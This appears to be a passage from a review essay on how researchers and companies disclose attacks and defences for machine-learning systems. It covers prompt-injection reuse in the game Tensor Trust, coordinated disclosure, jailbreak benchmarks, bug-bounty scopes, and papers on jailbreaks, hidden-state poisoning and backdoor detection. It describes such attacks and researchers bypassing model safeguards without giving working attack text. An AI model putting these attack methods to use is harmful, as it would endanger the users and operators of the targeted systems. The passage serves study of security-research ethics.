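The most detailed record of ordinary people reusing attacks comes from the online game Tensor Trust. Each player protected a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to break into other players' accounts using prompt injection. Players could see the full text of every attack on their own account and whether it had worked. The designers provided this history to help players repair their defences, and expected some to copy the attacks.

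In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They compared the attacks each player had received with others that were circulating among similar players at the same time but hadn't reached that player.

| What happened to the player | Share of attacks the player used on others within a week |
|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 10.0% |
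| It revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| It nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| It failed | 0.72% |
| It never reached the player | 0.03% |

Texts that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks studied but 23.2% of the successful break-ins. Some of that difference must come from selection, because players evidently chose what to copy by whether it had worked.

Seeing an attack rarely turned a player into an attacker. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 77 had received an attack before launching their first, and six of those used a received text for that first attack. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse an attack that succeeded than one that failed. Among players who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. If the same holds elsewhere, disclosure mainly helps people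 who are already attacking, and premise 2 depends on how many of them notice what is disclosed.

Players who returned after a break-in also usually changed their defences. They returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. In 78% of those cases they changed the defence, and in 45% they used the attack or a close variant on someone else, so many did both. After a change, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against other players (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). This estimate is based on 203 break-ins where the same kind of attack continued before and after the change.

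Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe the technique behind an attack without showing its full text, or show the text only after the victim has repaired the defence. They present this as something to test, since a summary might still teach the technique and withholding the text could slow repairs. The danger of copying was especially high in Tensor Trust, because the attack was ready to paste, the rules encouraged players to use it and the money wasn't real. A paper about a defence takes far more work to exploit, so the study is better evidence about releasing finished attacks alongside a defence than about explaining the defence.

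### When the attacker is a protester

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that an attacker's success is often not a loss to society, as this section has assumed so far. A defence protects whoever runs the model, and the people the model is used on may have good reasons to resist it. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that helps it identify one will also help it identify the other.

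They give examples for several kinds of attack that researchers normally try to prevent:

- Photographers could alter pictures of a demonstration so that software can't identify the people in them.
- Someone could use membership inference to find out whether a face-recognition company had trained on their photograph, which might help them bring a court case.
- Outsiders could use an inversion attack on a lender's model to check whether it takes account of race or sex.

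Defences against these attacks would block both misuse and scrutiny. For example, the defences Song and colleagues tested could keep a hospital patient's data private, but they could also keep people from learning that a company had used their faces.

Albert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical arms race that leads to more intrusive surveillance. Protesters wear masks, and the state adopts published methods for recognising partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software, so the state installs a publicly available toolkit that defends against it. Finally, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The individual techniques exist, but Albert and colleagues concede that the scenario may seem far-fetched. The phishing study suggests that real protesters, like real phishers, would mostly use simple methods.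 In that case, research on recognising masked faces could harm them more than research on adversarial clothing.

This changes the comparison in premises 4 and 8. If a published defence makes a police state's cameras harder to fool, the "defenders' gain" is part of the harm, and it may be a benefit when outsiders find a flaw in the defence. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily help, since a government could buy or develop the same defence privately, and protesters would then know less about what they faced.

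Albert and colleagues therefore concentrate on who receives the technology and what they do with it. They want vendors to check customers' human-rights records, refuse to strengthen systems against protesters, and build in logging and automatic shutdown when someone misuses a product. These controls suit a company that sells a finished system but are much harder to apply to a paper or a free toolkit. Albert and colleagues model their proposals on the spyware industry, which they acknowledge voluntary measures have had trouble restraining.

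## Disclosure rules in computer security and machine learning

Controls on customers come too late to help a researcher decide what to put in a paper. The closest thing to an established rule comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw tell whoever can fix it, wait a limited time and then publish. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed this rule, but a trained model is harder to fix than a program, and a paper about a defence may not report a flaw.

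### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw in a program mostly told the vendor privately or kept it to themselves. Since 1988, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. In its early years it usually said nothing in public until a fix was ready, and vendors, facing no publicity, were often slow to fix flaws.

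In 1993 a mailing list called Bugtraq gave researchers a place to publish everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes with a working attack. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that embarrassment made vendors act and that administrators needed the details to protect their own machines. But attackers could read the list too and use a flaw before anyone had a fix.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. It was "hard-won" after a long struggle between researchers and vendors, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, now covers the process, which usually goes like this:

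1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and starts work on a fix, and the two sides agree on a date for publication.
3. If the finder can't reach the vendor, or the flaw affects several vendors, a body such as CERT/CC passes on the report and coordinates the fixes.
4. The vendor releases the fix. The vendor, the finder or both then publish the flaw, with advice for the people it affects.
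5. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

Since 2000, CERT/CC has normally set the deadline at 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits up to 30 more days for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team gives the vendor only seven days.

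The fifth step distinguishes coordinated disclosure from the older practice of secrecy, because a vendor has a reason to fix a flaw that it knows will become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore object to reward programmes that make finders sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date.

The delay exists because attackers tend to move faster than defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that criminals have a strong motive to work on a new flaw at once, while defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance. It cites a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, in which attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Some of those attacks may have begun before the disclosure, so the figure doesn't show how many resulted from publication.

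### How machine learning borrowed the rule

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues wrote to the builders of all thirteen defences they broke in 2020, "in the spirit of responsible disclosure". Tramèr and colleagues report that the builders of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that the builders of the other didn't reply to the first message.

This resembled coordinated disclosure more in form than in purpose, since coordinated disclosure is meant to allow time for a fix. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the people who knew each defence best to let them verify the claims and look for mistakes in the attack. They received twelve acknowledgements, which make the results considerably more believable.

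A later case followed disclosure practice in software more closely. In 2024 Carlini and another group of colleagues found a way to extract part of a commercial language model by querying it. They reported this to OpenAI and published after the company had reduced the risk. OpenAI controlled the affected service, so it could change the service for all users at once.

Lent and colleagues want advance disclosure to become normal in research on the security of language-processing systems. They advise researchers to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before any publication and to state in the paper that they did so. If researchers can't contact those parties, they should try to contact others who are at risk, then decide whether to publish at all and explain the decision.

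Lent and colleagues recommend releasing a working demonstration of an attack where appropriate, because criminals will always find time to rebuild it from the paper, whereas defenders may not. This reasoning is plausible for skilled criminals but less convincing for the readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could run a finished program but couldn't write it. Lent and colleagues partly allow for this by asking researchers who consider their code too dangerous to release whether they should publish the attack at all.

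### Public results, private attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has been more secretive. In October 2026 it published a test of eight open-weight language models against known jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The consortium released some of the material and kept some for authorised auditors and researchers (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*).

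| | Published | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack; results for each type of harm and each type of attack, pooled over all the models | Each model's results for a particular type of harm or attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the altered prompts and the code |
| Automatic judge of the answers | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their prompts, the thresholds and the rules for combining verdicts |

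Preventing misuse is only one reason for the secrecy. If the prompts were public, developers could train their models on them, and the models could score well without becoming safer. If the judge were public, developers could tune their models' answers to score well with it. Goodhart's law applies here again, and it gives testers a reason to keep material private even when no criminal could use it.

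Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. For each type of harm, they asked how severe and widespread it could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether attackers lacked information or something else, such as materials. They were therefore especially careful about weapons that kill indiscriminately, where a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops attackers. They expect never to publish anything more detailed about these weapons than results pooled over all the models.

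The consortium reached a different view about child sexual exploitation, although such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told it that each model's results would be valuable to organisations that respond to this abuse. The consortium expects to publish these results once it can give proper margins of error. Results are therefore being withheld partly because they are unreliable, and not only for security. The current test used only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and its automatic judge still made too many mistakes.

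The consortium took all its attacks from research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so attackers could probably find many of them elsewhere. The controls are mostly useful for hiding which attacks worked best on which model, which attackers can't easily learn otherwise. But the controls also mean that outsiders have to take much of the analysis on trust. Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the attack programs under controlled access so far, by a member of the consortium.

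### What conferences require

Conferences have some power to enforce disclosure norms, because researchers want their papers accepted. At USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, reviewers for 2027 will judge the ethics of every submission, including how the research was done and its implications. The organisers may reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they want researchers to address ethical issues before starting the work. Davis, Chen and colleagues point out that the 2026 rules also required an analysis of stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might help or harm.

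USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* also requires authors to release their datasets, scripts and source code publicly and permanently, and the conference will reject even an accepted paper that doesn't comply. The 2026 submission rules allow exceptions, but authors who can't share the material must explain why in an appendix. A defender who wants to keep a detector's code private therefore has to justify doing so.

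NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a more specific rule for authors who expose a security vulnerability in a system. Under its Code of Ethics, which applies to 2026 submissions, they should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. NeurIPS also wants researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

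An author who follows the rule about owners can never publish if a company's procedure forbids publication permanently, although coordinated disclosure was meant to prevent this. Enforcement also seems less strict than at USENIX Security. A paper gets a separate ethics review mainly when someone on the programme committee flags it, and acceptance depends only on the main reviews (NeurIPS, 2026). The main reviewers should still take the Code into account.

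ACM CCS, another major security conference, largely follows USENIX. Its 2026 template has an ethics section after the 12-page main text that doesn't count towards the page limit. The template mentions responsible disclosure among other measures. Approval from a university ethics board is not strictly necessary and not always enough, so authors have to justify their own decisions.

Disclosure rules differ in their details because security researchers have no single ethical standard. Many conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, a US guide to research ethics from 2012, but it predates nearly all the work on adversarial examples in neural networks.

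### When there is no patch

A disclosure deadline makes most sense when the vendor can use the time to produce a fix, but there is often no easy fix for a trained model. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a huge dataset for training image generators, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The maintainers took the dataset offline, but developers who had already trained on it had to choose between retraining their models and accepting the risk, because no small code change could fix the problem. Disclosure still helped, because it let them make that choice knowing about the material.

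Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks. They think companies can usually fix one after learning about it. They reject Google's view that such problems need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic has replaced its classifiers, which supports their view, at least when the company runs the model on its own servers. But Nasr and colleagues' success against guardrails suggests that a persistent attacker will often find another jailbreak after the known ones are blocked.

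Even without a proper fix, a company could use 90 days to add a filter, warn its customers or withdraw a feature. After that, further silence is harder to justify. Customers remain exposed whether or not the weakness is disclosed, and they can't take precautions against a weakness they don't know about.

### When nobody can recall the model

When a model's weights are open, someone who finds a flaw can notify the original developer but not everyone who has a copy. Lent and colleagues still recommend trying to report the flaw, either by emailing the model's creators or by opening an issue on the platform that hosts it, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Issues on these platforms are usually public, so a detailed report there may amount to publishing the flaw immediately.

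How much it helps to delay publication depends on who the attack harms. Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of an open model that is vulnerable to prompt injection, and 700 install a corrected version during a 90-day delay. The delay protects those 700, because the companies are the victims and want the correction. If the weakness is a jailbreak, the person running the model may be the attacker, who will keep the old version. The delay then achieves little, unless the attackers would have taken much longer to find the jailbreak themselves.

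Lent and colleagues retell a thought experiment in which researchers know of a serious flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair, because its manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing the flaw would let patients make an informed decision about their own bodies, while staying silent would spare them worry about something they can't change. The thought experiment has no agreed answer, and coordinated disclosure doesn't supply one, because it requires somebody to coordinate with. A language model that its developer no longer maintains presents the same problem, although most users can switch models far more easily than a patient can replace an implant.

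### When the same weakness affects many vendors

An attack that transfers between models can affect companies whose models the finder never tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, in research by one of them, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, telling only one company would leave the others' users exposed. Telling all of them makes a leak more likely, and the finder may not know whom to contact.

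CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect several software vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for AI, which would accept reports year-round, grade them by a common standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would then give the companies limited time for repairs before helping the finder publish. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool will help only if AI companies respond to the reports.

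A common standard for grading the severity of flaws would also make deadlines easier to negotiate, since parties who disagree about how bad a flaw is are unlikely to agree on how long to wait. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, developed with partner companies, though so far it concentrates on cybersecurity.

Lent and colleagues raise the more mundane problem of workload. Machine-learning researchers often test many attacks on many models, but coordinated disclosure depends on personal contact with each affected organisation. Testing twelve attacks on eight models, for instance, could give researchers up to 96 combinations to report. A clearinghouse could reduce the number of messages, but people would still have to check the results and discuss fixes.

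Someone who finds a weakness in a defence may not be able to list everyone who should be warned. Wang and colleagues' attacks transferred between purifiers, so breaking one public purifier may reveal a weakness in private ones. A well-meaning researcher cannot warn a company that keeps its defence secret. The company could avoid this by publishing an address for reports and the general type of defence it uses, which are among the least useful facts for an attacker.

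### Jailbreaks that their finders hold back

Some people who find flaws publish them at once, while others keep them private. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic disputed the claim. In July the same person reportedly found a universal jailbreak and did not publish it.

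Withholding a working jailbreak keeps it from people who would misuse it, as long as nobody else finds it. But the public then has only the finder's word that it exists, which is weak evidence when the developer has disputed an earlier claim. Showing the jailbreak privately to the developer would allow a repair, and showing it to an independent body would also let someone other than the finder or the developer say whether it worked.

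### Cryptographic weaknesses in 2026

Two decisions about cryptography show how one company can reasonably publish one attack and withhold another. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so nobody needed time to replace anything.

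Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These are in the underlying mathematics, so they are not new. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

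The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

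This resembles coordinated disclosure in that the finders told a responsible authority first and left time for repairs, but the companies have given no date for publishing the details. Outsiders therefore don't know when they will be able to check the findings. Unlike most machine-learning weaknesses, these already have a remedy, although installing it across the internet will take years.

The announcement also narrowed attackers' search a little. They now know that there are weaknesses to find, that these are mathematical, and that the post-quantum standards don't share them. The companies presumably accepted this because few organisations would hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why.

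### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported care in disclosing such findings but opposed slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). One of her two main reasons is that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research, independent review and attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would leave less reason to trust it. The other is that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate researchers wouldn't stop an adversary from finding the same thing.

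She cites Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for post-quantum methods, as an example of useful scrutiny. The company published the work on 30 November, and it included a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a regular structure. The attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and it doesn't weaken systems based on unstructured lattices. Designers can take such results into account when they choose key sizes.

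Goldwasser's second reason resembles the argument that somebody else would soon have published anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe reject as a reason to publish. It is more persuasive here, because two companies separately made discoveries of this kind within months of each other. It doesn't show how soon a hostile group would follow, though, and a delay of even two years could help a lot if organisations used it to change their systems. Goldwasser would probably agree, since she calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

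Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to withhold attacks are weak precedents for hiding a defence. The post-quantum methods that they want everyone to adopt are public standards, and cryptographers usually respond to a dangerous attack by publishing another design.

### What this leaves for the author of a defence paper

Most of the rules apply to people who have found a flaw in someone else's system. The NeurIPS rule on vulnerabilities doesn't obviously apply to a paper that proposes a new kind of adversarial training. USENIX Security's rules do cover such a paper, since reviewers consider the implications of all submissions, but the published rules don't specify how much an attacker would have to learn from a defence before the authors should withhold anything.

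Lent and colleagues found defence papers whose authors described their methods as unlikely or even impossible to misuse, and one whose authors warned that criminals might study their defence to avoid it. The evidence from MELON and SnapGuard fits the warning better, though neither experiment shows that publishing did more harm than good.

A defence paper can also reveal a flaw in an existing system, even if it isn't presented as a flaw report. If a team tests its new guardrail with an attack that also gets past a commercial product, it should tell the company before publishing, as it would with any other flaw. The same applies if explaining a defence reveals a weakness in systems that already use it, as when Song and colleagues showed that adversarial training can leak training data. There are even fewer rules for privacy weaknesses like this one, because privacy research has no general equivalent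 of the disclosure requirement at security conferences.

If nobody uses the defence yet, the author can publish everything. A delay would protect no one, and publishing could let other researchers find the faults before a company adopts the defence. Most academic defences against adversarial examples are probably in this position.

A company with a deployed defence can publish the mechanism and withhold the parts it can change, as Uber did with its production prompt. It loses some credibility because outsiders can't reproduce the exact results, and it would have to justify the omission at a conference that requires code. It also needs a plan for when the withheld parts leak.

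When a paper exposes a weakness in other people's systems, the author can warn the operators 60 to 90 days before publication. Peer review often takes at least that long, so warning them at submission may not delay publication, provided the author doesn't post the paper online in the meantime. Early warning also spares reviewers a dilemma that Lent and colleagues describe, in which a reviewer who works for the affected company has to choose between protecting its customers and keeping the manuscript confidential.

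Researchers could also publish the defence and its code but restrict the attacks used to test it. The experiments in *Claudini* suggest that a library of working attacks helps later attackers a great deal, so restricting access to it could remove much of the danger. It would also make the defence harder to judge, which matters because weak tests were the most common fault in the thirteen defences that failed in 2020. Controlled access would let selected researchers examine the attacks, as MLCommons intends, but somebody has to decide who qualifies and keep answering requests for years. A university group may find that difficult because its students leave.

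The author could also publish only the test results, but these are of little use to other defenders, since most of the thirteen failed defences had good results too. Publishing nothing may be sensible for a company that wants to protect one product and asks no one else to rely on the method.

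## What researchers and companies do in practice

Researchers have read several hundred papers and company policies to find out how people handle these choices. None of these researchers set out to count how often people writing defence papers consider misuse, but one group published enough detail for a rough count.

### What authors wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial for Good?*, used these statements to study what adversarial machine learning researchers value. They searched the titles of all 1,918 accepted papers for words such as "robust" and "attack", checked the 154 matches by hand and kept 91. At least two of the four team members read each statement, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

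Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement. The authors assumed in 62 of these statements that making a model robust is good whatever the model is for. They did not assume this in 11, and the other 15 were unclear. They treated attackers as bad and defenders as good in 38 statements and rejected that view in 8. The other 42 were unclear.

Albert and colleagues conclude in their summary that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. The counts support this for the first assumption (70%) but not for the second (43%). Of the 46 statements that took a position on attackers, 83% treated them as the villains. The other 42 took no position, and nobody knows what those researchers thought about attackers, or whether they had considered the question.

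The conference had asked for the statements to cover negative consequences, but 43 of the 88 mentioned none, and 58 mostly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Security was the most common concern in the other 45. It came up in 23 statements, usually as a worry that somebody would misuse a published attack. The study doesn't separate attack papers from defence papers, so it can't show how many of those 23 statements came from defence papers.

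An author who thinks robustness is always good has little reason to ask who will use the defence. Albert, with different co-authors, had argued in 2020 that some attackers deserve to succeed, such as protesters avoiding face recognition, but the statements suggest that few people in the field were considering this. The sample may exaggerate this a little because it includes theoretical work, for example on streaming algorithms, where the "adversary" is a mathematical worst case and there may be no real attacker to consider.

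### Do authors of defence papers discuss misuse?

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language-processing systems, published between 2019 and 2024. They kept the words "attack" and "defense" out of their search terms so as not to influence the mix. In 41 of the papers they found no discussion of ethics at all. They don't compare attack papers with defence papers, but they list how they classified each one, and adding up the entries gives these totals:

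| Main contribution | Papers | Discuss ethics | Mention misuse | Link to usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 44 | 23 | 19 | 32 |
| Defence | 30 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Seven of the defence papers (23%) mention misuse, compared with 43% of the attack papers. All seven deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. None of the nine papers on defences against adversarial examples mentions misuse.

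Even the count of seven overstates the concern, because it includes papers whose authors mention misuse only to dismiss it. The seven include the authors mentioned earlier who called misuse unlikely or impossible, a team that presented its work as morally noble, and the one team that warned of attackers studying its defence. Lent and colleagues don't describe what the other three wrote. No study has counted how many defence authors consider that explaining their method could help an attacker, and this sample of thirty contains one clear case.

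Surprisingly, attack papers came with usable code 73% of the time and defence papers only 50% of the time, although a working attack is much more directly useful to a criminal. This gap is not good evidence that defenders were being cautious, because the list doesn't record why code was missing, and in four of the fifteen cases the authors had supplied a link, but it was broken or led to an empty repository. Outsiders would have had to rebuild half of these defences before testing them.

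None of the 80 papers reports coordinated disclosure. This is partly because many of the researchers worked with models they had trained themselves or with old public ones such as Google's BERT, where it is less obvious whom to warn. But those who attacked newer commercial models didn't report any disclosure either. Some may have told the company without mentioning it in the paper, and the count would not include them.

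### Naming a danger and acting on it

A study of more obviously dangerous work suggests that researchers often acknowledge possible misuse without reporting any concrete measure against it. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) read 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose authors had built AI agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In 57% of the papers, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the agent. Only 15% reported a concrete measure against this, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models.

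Researchers were much more careful about their own experiments. In 91% of the papers, they described some protection, such as running the agent in an isolated environment or having a person approve its actions. These steps keep the agent from causing accidents during testing, but they don't prevent someone who downloads it later from misusing it.

Twenty-one of the teams released their code, and six more published the attack prompts without the full code. Four withheld the code or restricted access for security reasons, and 23 didn't say in their papers whether the agent was available. Nine teams deliberately bypassed a language model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the model's developer. Three other teams contacted a developer about dangerous abilities they had seen in the model.

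Happe and Cito point out that most of the papers predate the ethics rules that security conferences introduced for 2026, so the papers mostly show what researchers did before those rules were enforced. The papers also cover only attack research. Still, people who build a tool for breaking into computers can hardly miss the risk, and most of them at most mentioned it, so there is little reason to expect more from researchers who see their work as protective.

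### Whom would a researcher tell?

Companies may be responsible for some of this silence. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists. By August 2025, 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Another 16% accepted reports under a written policy without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel that the researchers could find.

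Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Developers of large models did better than the rest. About half mentioned these weaknesses, and only 8% had no channel. The table shows how often policies listed some of the main weaknesses as eligible or ineligible.

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
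| Corrupting the training data | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of weaknesses that endanger their customers' data or their own intellectual property. They are much less interested in reports that a user can get a model to produce something it shouldn't. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and fully preventing them may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Other companies regarded such behaviour as expected, or wanted proof that it affected security.

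These limits are understandable for a programme that pays per bug. But Google's first reason leaves out people outside the session, whom a user might harm with a jailbroken model's help. The second reason is close to Zingg and colleagues' argument that flaws in language models are hard to patch, and here companies that sell such models are making it.

Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, excluded reports about AI behaviour from their bounties but directed them to a separate, unpaid channel. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had no policy on AI weaknesses but had still repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. Nine companies, among them Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, encouraged reports about AI and explained what they wanted.

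At least twenty companies revised their policies in 2024 to deal with AI, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025, so some of these figures are probably out of date. Piao and colleagues also couldn't see the rules of the private programmes that ten of the companies ran.

The advice to warn a company 60 to 90 days before publication is easier for researchers to follow for some attacks than for others. Companies are usually eager to hear about attacks that steal a model's parameters through its public interface, but a researcher who gets past a guardrail with a jailbreak may find that the company's website says this isn't a vulnerability. Reporting is harder still when a company builds its product on another company's model, because an outsider may not know whose model has the flaw. Piao and colleagues want companies that use another company's model to pass reports on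 to the model's developer or reveal which model they use.

### Five papers from 2026

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested three commercial language models in 15 conversations and jailbroke them in four. The prompts that worked are available only on request, because their exact wording could help people misuse the models. Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three companies before publishing, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw.

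Both decisions are open to question. The released material includes a language model trained to write such attacks without refusing, so a reader who can't get the original prompts can produce new ones. Even if a strategy is well known, a company may not know that a particular version still works on its newest model. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt. Emailing each company would have taken little effort and might have led to a fix.

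Other researchers in a similar position did write to the companies. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) describes an attack that combines ways of getting past several defences. Its developers reported the attack to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026, before submitting the paper. But they also provide a database of the attack's features and prompt templates so that others can check the work.

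Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) released the code and test questions for *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* and defended doing so in the paper. They studied models that carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at it, and found short phrases that overwrite the summary, so that the model loses information from earlier in the text. They argue that peer-reviewed publication, "rather than obscurity", serves the community better, because without publication determined attackers could still discover the weakness while developers would stay unaware of it. This repeats premise 5, and they offer no evidence of how soon an attacker would have found the weakness.

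Their paper also gives a good example of an explanation that helps both attackers and defenders. They measured activity inside one of these models and found that the stronger the signal in one middle layer, the worse the model remembered (a correlation of −0.97). They then searched automatically for phrases that maximise this signal, and the best one did more damage than six of the seven phrases they had written by hand. An earlier search, aimed at the first layer, had mostly produced weaker attacks than the handwritten phrases. In later work they used signals of the same kind to build a detector, which scored 99.3% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. This shows how studying a model's inner workings can improve an attack within a single paper, though it isn't a case of a published defence helping attackers, because the model had no defence in these experiments. The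 ethics statement covers misuse in general and doesn't discuss this finding separately.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents a detector for prompt injections that wait for a trigger. The detector's developers take a more restrictive approach, offering it and their generator of test attacks only to vetted researchers who ask. They also follow coordinated disclosure for the commercial products they tested. Restricting the generator fits the evidence from *Claudini*, but restricting the detector makes it harder for outsiders to find its faults.

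Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found the same variety when they surveyed fifty papers related to attacks that use diffusion models. Some researchers had released their code openly, some had delayed release, and some had included a statement on responsible disclosure. Alotaibi and Ahmed decline to say who was right, but they think the field would benefit from "a more uniform norm".

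Alotaibi and Ahmed justify their survey by arguing that everything in it was already public, and that a clearer overview helps defenders more than attackers, who would read several dozen papers anyway. This leaves out attackers who wouldn't read several dozen papers but might read one survey. They could find a section on four defences that nobody had yet tested with an adaptive attack of this type, and a suggestion that a method from image research might work on them. Honest testers need the same information, and Alotaibi and Ahmed plainly meant it for them.

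### What stated reasons can't show

An ethics statement is good evidence of what its authors considered, or at least of what they thought reviewers expected them to consider. They write it before anyone outside has used the work, so any claim in it about the balance of benefit and harm is a forecast, and poor evidence of what publication did. None of these studies later checked whether the forecasts came true.

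Researchers also use the same reason to justify different decisions. Owiredu-Ashley gave "this is already known" as a reason for not warning companies, and Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it as a reason for publishing a survey. It may be correct in both cases, but readers can't tell from it how many attackers already knew, or how much time the paper saved the rest. A more useful statement would include details that others can check, such as the date the authors told a company and whether the attack still worked afterwards.

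Stricter conference rules will probably make ethics statements longer. Longer statements alone won't be evidence that researchers have become more careful, because if a poor ethics section can get a paper rejected, researchers have a strong reason to write a good one however careful they were.

Studies of published papers also miss the researchers who showed the most restraint, because they published nothing. Suppose that out of 100 teams with risky results, 10 publish nothing and 5 of the other 90 restrict their code. A study of the published papers will find restraint in about 6% of cases, when the true figure is 15%. It will also miss researchers who quietly warned a company and never mentioned it.

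To measure the effects of publishing, researchers would have to follow a set of defence papers for a few years and record who broke each defence, whether anyone repaired it and whether the method turned up in real attacks. Comparing papers published with and without code could mislead, because authors may hold back code when they think the risk is high. Defences published without code could then have worse outcomes even if withholding it helped.
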